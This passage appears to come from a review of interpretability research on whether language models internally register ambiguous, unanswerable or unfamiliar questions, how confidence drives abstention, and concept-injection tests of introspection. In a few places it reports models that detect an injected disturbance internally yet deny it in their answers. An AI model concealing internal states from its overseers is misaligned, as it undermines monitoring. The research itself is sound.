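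*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found a similar gap with ambiguous questions, such as "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" Models could often identify such a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification when they had to answer it. They may have detected the ambiguity without acting on it, or checked for it only when prompted.

Activations also do not always reveal more than a model's answers. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions. On three tests of knowledge, a direction in the activations identified right answers less accurately than the models' own choices in all 36 comparisons. On a fourth test, built around common misconceptions, the direction did better than 11 of the 12 models, but it did nearly as well when given the answers without the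 questions. These experiments tested correctness, not comprehension, but they are a reason to compare any probe with the best method that uses only the model's output.

If a model doesn't act on a signal, engineers can use a probe to act on it. The researchers who used CREPE tried this with Llama-3.1-8B. Under the ordinary prompt, the model challenged none of 120 false premises. When they told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the premises in sound questions, in one case denying that the ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic. When they gave this instruction only if a probe indicated a problem, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and only 14% of the sound ones.

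Kamiński and colleagues used a probe to decide when a model should ask a question during a conversation. In one conversation about muffins, the probe prompted Qwen3.5-9B to ask how many muffins were on each tray and then what they cost. On the third turn the probe failed to detect that information about a donation was still missing, and the model calculated takings of $144. It corrected this to $108 once it had that information. Across all the conversations, the probe made premature answers less common in all four models, but only two of them solved significantly more tasks than without it, and Qwen solved fewer. Qwen did no better even when the researchers replaced the probe's predictions with the correct labels, so better detection alone would not have been enough to improve its results.

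With the probe attached, the combined system has a self-check, but someone outside the model trained and connected the part that does the recognising.

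## Changing internal signals to see whether they control abstention and confidence

A probe can detect a flawed question from a model's activations even if the model never uses that information. To find out whether it does, researchers strengthen, weaken or replace the internal signal and see whether the model behaves differently. They usually measure abstention, in which the model declines to answer or asks for clarification. One simple reason to abstain is that the model has no information about the person or thing in the question.

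### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this in Google's Gemma 2 models using the names of basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

To compare the activations at the last token of each name, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

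$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here *b* is a constant vector, each direction *d<sub>j</sub>* is a "feature", and *a<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of that feature. For any piece of text, nearly all the strengths are zero. A feature that is active only in certain contexts often has a recognisable meaning.

The features that best separated known from unknown names of all four kinds were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The second feature may have been detecting unfamiliar combinations of words, but it can't have been detecting only rare words, since "20", "angry" and "men" are all common.

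Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which had learned only to predict text. They then tested whether the same features affected the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had also trained to decline some questions it couldn't answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature made it refuse almost every time, for all four kinds of name, and also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature made refusals slightly less common.

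The vector added in these interventions was about twice as long as the activation itself, so large that a model might refuse even if it normally made little use of the feature. A second intervention is more informative because it added nothing to the activations. The researchers edited the model's weights so that no component could write in the direction of the unknown-name feature, and refusals became much less common. So the model seems to use this direction when it declines a question. The effects of these interventions were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

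The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Early in the network, attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token. Later, certain attention heads (separate units within an attention block) carry facts about the name from there to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names, while adding the known-name feature increased it.

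The unknown-name feature could cause a refusal in two ways. It might act as a second-order signal that the model lacks the facts, or it might interfere with first-order recall, so that the model refuses because it has retrieved nothing. Counting refusals can't distinguish between the two.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of uncertainty at the last token before the answer. In a small Gemma chat model, one feature tended to differ in strength between right and wrong answers (AUROC 0.73). In ordinary text, the same feature was active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and on a news report that a fire's cause was still under investigation. It may therefore represent the general idea that something is unknown, regardless of who doesn't know it. The model would need a further step to use that idea to assess its own answer.

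### A default that familiarity switches off

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) identified a related circuit in which refusing is the default. As Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) describe it in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, features indicating a known name suppress this default, so the model answers. If they suppress it by mistake, the model may invent an answer. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this with interventions that produced both refusals and invented answers.

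Ferrando and colleagues asked a model about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, and it refused to answer. When they added the known-name feature, it answered with invented information. The intervention added a signal of familiarity but no facts. A name the model has seen often but learned little about might have the same effect without any intervention. Readers can make a similar mistake when familiar terms make them feel they have understood an article.

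If refusal is the default, a model can abstain without detecting a problem, because nothing has registered as familiar. The self-check would then be a test for familiarity, with no separate signal of incomprehension to find. But the unknown-name features in Gemma are active when a name is unfamiliar, so that model seems to have a positive signal of unfamiliarity as well.

Either mechanism would be a narrow check. A model can recognise every name in a question and still misunderstand it. For example, it can recognise Moses in a question about the ark without noticing that the name should be Noah.

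### Ambiguous and unanswerable questions

Some questions contain only familiar words but leave out information needed to answer them. The answer to "Who was the president in 1989?", for example, depends on the country. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations on ambiguous questions with those on clearer versions of the same questions. They used two datasets, AmbigQA and SituatedQA, and averaged the activations over all the tokens in each question.

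Much of the difference was in very few neurons, here meaning individual numbers in the activation vector. Adding random noise to one neuron made the probe much less accurate for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B required noise in three. The same neurons mattered in both datasets.

The researchers then tried to make each model abstain on 500 ambiguous questions per dataset that it had answered directly. They steered either these few neurons or the whole activation:

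| Model | Neurons steered | Abstention, AmbigQA / SituatedQA | Abstention when steering the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 18% / 24% | 69% / 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 52% / 50% | 63% / 93% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 13% / 12% | 54% / 57% |

Steering the same neurons in the opposite direction turned between 17% and 56% of abstentions into direct answers. These effects are large given that steering changed only one to three of the thousands of values in the activation, but in most cases the rest of the activation contributed more.

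It is less certain that these neurons represent ambiguity. The clear versions of the questions often contain extra information, such as a year or a country, so the neurons might respond to its absence. The signal was also readable before layer 5, early enough that it might reflect a surface cue. The steering direction came from comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones on which the model had abstained, so it may have combined ambiguity with abstention. The steering tests used only ambiguous questions, so they don't show whether the same steering would make a model abstain on clear ones.

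*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Each question came with a passage, and the models were told to write "unanswerable" if the passage didn't answer it. The researchers computed candidate directions at every layer and at several positions after the question, then kept the one that most increased the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The best directions were near the middle of the network.

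Adding the chosen direction at full strength made the models abstain on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of the answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced these figures to 19.4% and 2.0%. Adding the direction should cause false alarms on answerable questions whether it carries a signal that information is missing or only makes the word "unanswerable" more likely. The researchers had selected it for making that word more likely.

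The direction also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly accurately without steering, so it does carry some information about them. Even after the researchers subtracted it, the models were about ten times as likely to abstain on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Either the models had another way of distinguishing them, or the subtraction was too weak to remove the signal completely.

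### Matched pairs

If the ambiguous questions in an experiment come from one source and the clear ones from another, the difference between the activations they produce will also reflect any difference in style or topic. Itai and colleagues reduced this problem by building pairs of questions that shared a template. To make a question ambiguous, they might remove the year from "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?", so that it could refer to several films. To test missing knowledge, they replaced the novel in "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with the fictional *Starlight Reverie*.

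They calculated one direction for ambiguity and another for missing knowledge, each from 64 pairs. Like Du and Hu, they took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question in the pairs and scaled it to a length of 1. They did this at each layer, using the last token. For example, if activations had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) for ambiguous questions and (1, 1) for clear ones, the difference would be (2, 0) and the direction (1, 0). Steering with a strength of 16 would add (16, 0) to the activation.

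The researchers steered Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, on 128 new pairs of each kind. Adding either direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Steering in the early layers often produced garbled text. Random directions had no consistent effect, and directions from unmatched questions had weaker effects than those from matched pairs. This supports the idea that comparing matched questions isolates more of what controls abstention.

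The researchers asked Qwen when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. Without steering, the model confidently answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added at layer 19, it wrote in its reasoning that the question was ambiguous because there were several pieces of legislation, and asked which bill the user meant. Itai and colleagues interpret this as a change in the model's recognition of uncertainty. The model's reason was specific to the question, so the response was more than a stock refusal, but a push towards abstaining could also have led it to produce such a reason.

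At the layers where each direction worked best, the directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge had a cosine similarity of 0.163, an angle of about 81 degrees, so they were mostly different. But they overlapped much more than chance would produce, because unrelated directions in a space with 2,560 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Steering with one direction also affected abstention on the other kind of question.

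The shared part could be a general signal that something is wrong with a question, or a step towards declining to answer that comes after separate checks for ambiguity and missing knowledge. The overlap increased in later layers, closer to the output, which fits the second explanation slightly better.

### Does confidence govern abstention?

A model could also abstain because it expects its answer to be wrong, whatever the reason. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in four phases with 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers.

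In Phase 1, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option, adjusted to match how often such answers were right. In a separate run, they showed each model its answer and had it describe its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

In Phase 2, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option for not answering. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. The researchers modelled its choices with a logistic equation:

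$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)}}$$

*C* is the confidence from Phase 1, and *D* is how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 other runs. The weights *β* come from fitting the equation to the model's choices. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. On the fitted curve, the chance of abstaining falls gradually, from about 73% at a confidence of 57% to about 27% at a confidence of 97%.

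The researchers measured confidence before abstention was an option, so the choice to abstain can't have influenced it. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant information could be found on Wikipedia. It was still far from a complete explanation, since the statistical model with confidence alone scored 0.11 on a common measure of fit where 1 is perfect.

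Phase 3 tested causation by steering Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. To make the steering vector, the researchers compared 25 questions on which the model's best answer was much more probable than abstaining with 25 on which the margin was small. Without steering, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

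A mediation analysis then estimated how steering produced this effect. It might have changed the model's confidence, or it might have changed the rule that turns a given level of confidence into a decision. To estimate the contribution of confidence, the researchers multiplied the effect of steering on confidence by the effect of confidence on abstention, and divided the result by the total effect of steering:

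$$\frac{a_1 b_1}{c} = \frac{-0.55}{-0.82} \approx 67\%$$

Changes in the decision rule accounted for another 26%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence is the main route by which steering affects abstention.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks because "confidence" in Phase 3 included the probability of the abstention option. That probability helped determine which questions were used to build the steering vector, and the researchers subtracted it when they calculated the change in confidence. A model that picks its most probable option will abstain whenever abstaining is the most probable option, so a vector that only made the model more likely to write "5", the number for abstaining, could have produced much the same result. Phase 2 avoids this problem but shows only a correlation.

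In Phase 4, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o's choices depended about equally on the threshold and on its confidence from Phase 1. It was much more cautious than instructed. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%.

Gemma hardly ever abstained under the original instructions until the threshold passed 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. Whether a confidence signal controls a model's behaviour can therefore depend on the wording of the instructions.

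### One signal or a separate evaluation?

Neuroscientists have two main accounts of confidence. On a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal that produced the answer, so the system is confident when the option it chooses has much more support than the others. On a second-order account, a separate process evaluates the answer using at least partly independent information, and can detect an error after the system has committed to an answer. Nozari and Roelofs had a similar dispute over whether slips of the tongue are detected through conflict between words or through comparison with the intended meaning.

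The probability a language model assigns to each answer is a natural first-order measure of its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence expressed in words predicted abstention in all four models they tested, even after they controlled for this probability. This held even though the verbal ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

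This result counts against the idea that abstention depends only on the probability of the chosen answer, but it doesn't establish a second-order process. Both measures might be imperfect readings of a single, richer first-order signal. Kumaran and colleagues accept that their results fit a second-order account but don't rule out others.

### Tracing a confidence report through the model

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated where a model's verbal confidence ratings come from. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then a line break, instructions listing ten levels of confidence, and finally "Confidence:".

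The model might work out its confidence only at this final colon, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might form a confidence signal as it finishes reading the answer and retrieve it later. The line break is a good place to look for an early signal because the model has no access to the request for a rating at that point, as attention can't draw on later text. However, the prompt begins by telling the model that it will see its own earlier answer, which might hint that a judgement will follow.

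Steering showed that a signal at the line break could influence the rating. The researchers took the difference between the activations for high- and low-confidence answers, using only correct answers. Adding this difference raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered it. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, and had no effect at the token just after the line break. It was much weaker than in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, at 6% or 15% of the length of the activation. But steering can add a signal that the model wouldn't normally have at that position.

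**Patching** tested whether the activation that the model itself produces there is enough to affect the rating. The researchers first replaced the tokens of the answer with an uninformative average, which reduced the model's confidence to the lowest level. They then restored the original activation at one position and one layer, and measured how much of the lost confidence returned:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{C_{\text{patched}} - C_{\text{corrupted}}}{C_{\text{original}} - C_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

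Restoring the activation at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. A rating that had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, for example, would rise to about 0.24. Restoring the activation at the next token recovered nothing (−1.4%). Restoring it at the final colon in the late layers recovered almost everything, as expected, because the model converts the activation there directly into its rating.

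**Ablation** tested whether the ratings depend on the signal when everything else is intact. Replacing the activation at the line break with an average over many questions somewhat disrupted the ratings, most around layer 25. At the final colon, the disruption began after layer 30. The same replacement at the token after the line break had no effect.

The activation at the line break might still carry the answer itself, from which a later process could work out confidence. A swapping experiment made this less likely. The researchers replaced the activation for a high-confidence answer with one from a different question. If the replacement came from another high-confidence answer, the general disruption lowered the rating somewhat. If it came from a low-confidence answer, the rating fell further, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Replacing low-confidence activations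 with high-confidence ones raised low ratings. So the activation carries something related to confidence that transfers between questions, though this could include cues such as how familiar a topic is.

The researchers used **attention blocking** to trace how information about confidence reached the rating. They prevented one position from drawing on another and counted how often the rating changed. Blocking the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, so the model was not computing its confidence from scratch at that point.

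With the long instructions, blocking the colon from attending to the line break also made little difference. More than a hundred tokens lay between them, and some of them may have relayed the signal. The researchers therefore wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. With this prompt, blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, mainly in layers 22 to 28. Blocking the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%, mainly in layers 30 to 36. The order of the layers suggests the signal goes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

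### Why the partial effects matter

Restoring the line break brought back only about a quarter of the lost confidence, so most of the information must also depend on other positions or layers. In another blocking experiment with the long prompt, 70% of the ratings changed when no later token could attend to the answer, and 40% still changed when only the line break could. That connection therefore preserved only part of the model's normal behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored signal as the dominant route, though not the only one.

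They also tested Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Patching and swapping worked at the line break, but ablation there had no more effect than at the next token. Probes found information about confidence throughout the reasoning, especially towards the end, so other copies of the information may have made up for the one removed. A component may therefore be part of the self-check even if ablating it changes nothing.

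Steering at the last token before the answer had a large effect on abstention in the multiple-choice experiment, but steering at the equivalent position had no effect in the experiment on confidence ratings. This may be because the model chooses between answering and abstaining at that position in the multiple-choice experiment, whereas the confidence rating comes after the answer and seems to depend on a signal that forms once the answer is complete. A model could have one check before it answers and another afterwards.

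Kumaran and colleagues take the lack of an effect before the answer as evidence for a second-order account, because a first-order signal should already be present when the model produces the answer. They also found that six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's words together accounted for only 10% of the variation in verbal confidence, while activations at the line break accounted for a further 38%.

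However, that figure comes from layer 40, well after the layers where interventions at the line break worked best. Word probabilities are also a crude measure of how strongly a model supports an answer. A model might split its probability between "the USA" and "the United States", even though both name the same country. Some of the extra 38% could therefore reflect a first-order signal that word probabilities don't capture.

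Even if Gemma evaluates its finished answer separately, it might evaluate another model's answer the same way, because it read its own earlier answer as part of the prompt.

### Confidence without understanding

Confidence in an answer is also different from understanding the question. A model may have little confidence only because it can't recall a fact. It can also misread a question and still be confident in its answer. The unsteered Qwen did something like this when it gave a date for "the bill" without asking which one.

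The two went together to some extent when Qwen3-4B misread maths problems in Kang and colleagues' experiment, but hardly at all on the Reddit questions with false presuppositions. Kumaran and colleagues' two main experiments used factual questions with correct answers, so low confidence would usually have meant that the model couldn't recall a fact. They didn't test whether the signal at the line break also falls when a model misunderstands a question.

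## Altering a model's internal state and asking whether it notices

Researchers can steer a model's confidence up or down without learning whether the model notices the change. In concept injection, they add a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the model's internal state and ask whether it notices anything unusual there. The model reads the same text whether or not they add the vector, so the text can't give away the answer. The researchers also know whether they added the vector, so they can check the model's answer, which they can rarely do when a person or a model reports being confused.

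### Injecting a "thought"

Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tested the company's Claude models in this way in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations at every position from just before this question to the end of the answer.

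To succeed, a model had to say that it detected a thought before it had mentioned the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The publicly released versions of Claude made no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

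The failures took several forms. Given the vector for "ocean", Opus 4.1 wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another trial it denied detecting anything, broke off after writing the word "amphitheaters", and only then reported an injection. Lindsey doesn't count such cases as successes, because the model could have learned of the injection by reading what it had just written.

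This exclusion follows from one of Lindsey's four criteria for introspection. A report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. A model may call itself a transformer only because it was trained to, in which case the report would be accurate but wouldn't depend on the model's state. The causal link must also be internal, so it can't run through the model's own output. The model must also represent the fact about its state before putting it into words. Lindsey accepts that the experiment gives only indirect evidence for this last criterion.

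### Why "yes" is harder to explain than "bread"

Suppose researchers steer a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", as it would without steering, and the steering then makes "love" the most likely next word. The answer is correct, but the model need not have detected anything before it wrote the word.

The word "yes" has no such connection with bread. For a model that normally answers "no" to say "yes", some process has to turn the presence of an unrelated concept into a different answer about the model itself. Lindsey suggests that this process compares the model's internal state with the state one would expect from the context.

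In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured naming separately from detection in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. To test naming, they started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let it finish the sentence. The model named the concept more often when they injected it in later layers, but detection was best when they injected it in the middle layers. This makes sense if an injection near the output can easily influence the next word but leaves few layers in which any process could register it.

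A model can also mistake an injected concept for something in its input. When Lindsey injected "dust" too strongly, the model reported a faint speck of dust. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a test for this mistake in models that process images. The model names the main object in a picture, answers whether a concept was injected, and names that concept. If the picture shows a laptop and the researchers inject "airplane", the right answers are "laptop", "yes" and "airplane". A model that names the airplane as the visible object fails, even if it also reports the injection.

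### A default "No" and what switches it off

Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma that produce the "yes" when it is asked whether it notices a change to its internal state. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37, and detection rates varied widely. Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and never detected "monuments". It made no false alarms.

They first replaced the output of each later block with its average output from runs without an injection. Doing this to the attention blocks made little difference. Replacing the output of the feed-forward block in layer 45 had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This was also the only block whose output significantly increased reports of an injection when copied from a run with an injection into one without. But more than half of the detections remained after the replacement, so layer 45 can't be the whole mechanism.

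The researchers looked inside the feed-forward blocks using transcoders, separate networks that approximate what a block computes using features that people can often interpret. They found two groups. "Gate" features, in layers 45 to 61, push the answer towards "No". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger. "Evidence carriers", most common in layer 38, just after the injection, become more active as it gets stronger. This suppresses the gates, so the model no longer answers "No" by default.

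The main gate becomes less active whether researchers add a concept vector or subtract it. A feature that responds to only one direction couldn't do this alone, but two carriers and a gate could. In a simplified version, *s* is the strength of the injection, with a negative value for the opposite direction:

$$e_1 = \max(0, s), \qquad e_2 = \max(0, -s)$$

$$\text{gate} = \max\bigl(0,\; b - w(e_1 + e_2)\bigr)$$

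If *b* is 10 and *w* is 2, the gate's activity is 10 with no injection and 2 when *s* is 4 or −4. Gemma has hundreds of thousands of carriers, which together cover many directions. Some are specific to a subject, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and changes of topic in ordinary text.

The researchers tested the gates by changing their activity directly:

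| Condition | Injections reported |
|---|---|
| Injection, with no other change | 39.5% |
| Injection, with the gates returned to their normal activity | 10.1% |
| No injection, with the gates set as if there had been one | up to 25.1% |

The second condition, which Macar and colleagues call an ablation, restores the gates to the activity they would have had without an injection rather than silencing them, and the model returns to its default "No". In the third condition, changing the gates alone sometimes made the model report an injection that never happened, but less often than a real injection did, so the gates are only partly sufficient.

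Returning the gates to normal had a much smaller effect on naming the concept. When the researchers supplied the start of the answer, Gemma's success rate fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The intervention therefore impaired the report of a disturbance more than the information about the concept, much as silencing area 9 impaired monkeys' bets but not their memories.

Removing the carriers' contribution roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. But removing the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly, so no small group of them seems to be necessary for it.

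The researchers chose the gates because these features directly favour "No" over "Yes" as the next word, and many of them are also active around negative answers in ordinary text. The gates may therefore be involved more in reporting a disturbance than in registering it. If so, registration would be spread across the many carriers and whatever combines their effects.

### A product of preference training

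Gemma's base model couldn't do the task. It reported an injection on 42.3% of trials without one and about as often on trials with one. The main gate's response to injections was also much weaker in this model.

Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from several stages of training, to find out which stage produces the ability. The version trained to imitate good answers still raised many false alarms. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

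The researchers then trained the imitation-stage model in several ways and subtracted its false-alarm rate from its detection rate:

| Further training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Preference optimisation | +14.4 points |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 points |
| Preference optimisation with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

Training on any one of the subject areas in the data produced some of the ability, so the contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter more than their subject. Macar and colleagues don't know why. A firm default "No" may be part of the reason, because a model that often claims to detect thoughts when there are none doesn't have a reliable answer that a disturbance could change.

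Training can also hide a model's ability to detect injections. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that helps trigger refusals, the detection rate at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse requests.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found another sign of unreported detection in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. On trials where the models had denied an injection, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell towards the output. The models may have detected a disturbance and failed to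 report it, like the children who might have noticed an error in a story and kept quiet.

### Attention heads in a different task

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a different set of components. They gave models a list of ten labelled words and added a concept vector at one of the words or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own output as a clue.

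They tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B, using concepts chosen because the models located them well. Averaged over six sets of labels, the models found the right position on 44 to 66% of injection trials, where guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. The models correctly answered "none" on 63 to 89% of the other trials. Llama was the least reliable, and with two of the six sets of labels it reported a position on most trials without an injection.

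The researchers selected 32 "gate heads" among the attention heads in the middle layers of each model, about 3 to 4% of all its heads. When they copied the outputs of these heads from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model reported a position more often. To suppress such reports, they searched separately for a second group of 32 heads and copied its outputs from a run without an injection into a run with one.

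One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select the position. In one experiment, the gate heads received outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads received outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router's word on 38 to 40% of trials and the gate's word on 3 to 5%. But when the gate heads had their normal outputs, the position information in the router heads wasn't enough to restore the reports. So a model can have information about where a disturbance is without reporting that there is one.

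Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much, and the task may explain part of this difference. Their procedure is based on Lindsey's, in which the vector is also present at the position where the model begins its answer, so a feed-forward block can respond to it there. In Zou and colleagues' task, the disturbance is at an earlier word, and only attention can carry information from that word to the answer. The model also has to report a location, which gives the router heads a task that a yes-or-no question does not.

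The methods differ too. Zou and colleagues searched only for attention heads and left the role of the feed-forward blocks for later work. They also chose the heads as a group, so each could have a small effect alone, which is compatible with Macar and colleagues' result. In both studies, the components that control whether the model reports a disturbance are largely distinct from those that supply the details (the concept in one task and the position in the other). But the two kinds of gate may be parts of one mechanism or of two separate ones. Running both tasks on the same model would help show which.

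### A push towards "Yes"

A strong disturbance might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, and this seems to happen in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared how an injection affected answers to the question about injected thoughts and to a factual question whose answer was "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the injection pushed answers towards "yes" almost identically for the two questions (r = 0.999). This shift therefore gave no evidence that these models detected the injection, although larger ones may behave differently.

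Lindsey used a similar control with Opus 4.1, asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". Injections didn't increase the number of "yes" answers. Lindsey also considered whether the model might report a detection just so that it could talk about the concept. In another version of the prompt, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections.

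Macar and colleagues add an argument about directions. Suppose a single direction *d* pushes Gemma towards "yes", and the researchers steer with the difference between two concept vectors, *A* − *B*. The size of the push is *d* · (*A* − *B*). Reversing the vector reverses the sign of the push:

$$d \cdot (B - A) = -\,d \cdot (A - B)$$

At most one of the two vectors should then cause a "yes", but both did for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts. A single direction therefore can't be the full explanation. Control questions remain important because the result is still consistent with a process in which any strong disturbance weakens a general habit of answering "no".

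Lederman and Mahowald used stricter control questions. Qwen showed little tendency to say "yes" to plain questions, but it said "yes" more often when the questions resembled the injection prompt. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, it claimed 29% of the time under the strongest injections that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. It also agreed, in 16.3% of its coherent answers, that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

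Qwen reported injections in itself more often than any of these absurdities at that layer, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect. But part of the raw detection rate must come from such a push, which depends on the style of the question. Zou and colleagues' task is less open to this objection, since a push towards "yes" wouldn't help a model choose the right one of ten words.

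### Detecting something without knowing what

Models that correctly report an injection often name the wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts and collected 4,733 wrong guesses from Qwen, of which 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete, pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models were identifying the injected concept imperfectly, their wrong guesses should have been closer to it.

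Further experiments separated detecting an injected concept from naming it. In one, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word, as if the model had said it. This improved naming more than detection, and caused no false alarms when nothing was injected. In another, they stopped steering before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or late layers.

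The third experiment measured when Qwen's guesses appeared in its answers. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer. Its claim to have detected something was often clear from the first token. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects that something is unusual, and that continued steering then sometimes pushes it towards the right word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who make up plausible reasons for their own behaviour.

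The finding that Gemma always misses "monuments" but nearly always detects "trees" is compatible with a signal that doesn't identify the concept. A smoke detector can likewise be more sensitive to some kinds of smoke than others without indicating which kind it has found. As Anderson and Perlis argued, such a signal can still be enough for a self-check.

### Strange prompts mistaken for tampering

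A detector that doesn't identify content may not identify causes either. Singh and colleagues, who argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection, asked whether models respond to an intervention on their activations or just to something unusual. They added a condition that changed only the prompt, which began with a long series of statements such as "You are obsessed with apples" and "Everything revolves around apples", followed by the usual question about injected thoughts.

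When the models could say only whether or not a thought had been injected, they often mistook the prompt's effects for an injection. Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues found the gates, did so for 48.5% of these prompts. It reported only 10.9% of real injections and gave no false alarms on ordinary prompts. The low detection rate may be partly because Singh and colleagues injected at a different layer from Macar and colleagues.

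The models had no way to answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, and being told to obsess about apples is arguably a thought that came from the researcher. So Singh and colleagues also ran a version with three possible answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B with one wording of the instructions:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
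| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Added a vector | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Changed only the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

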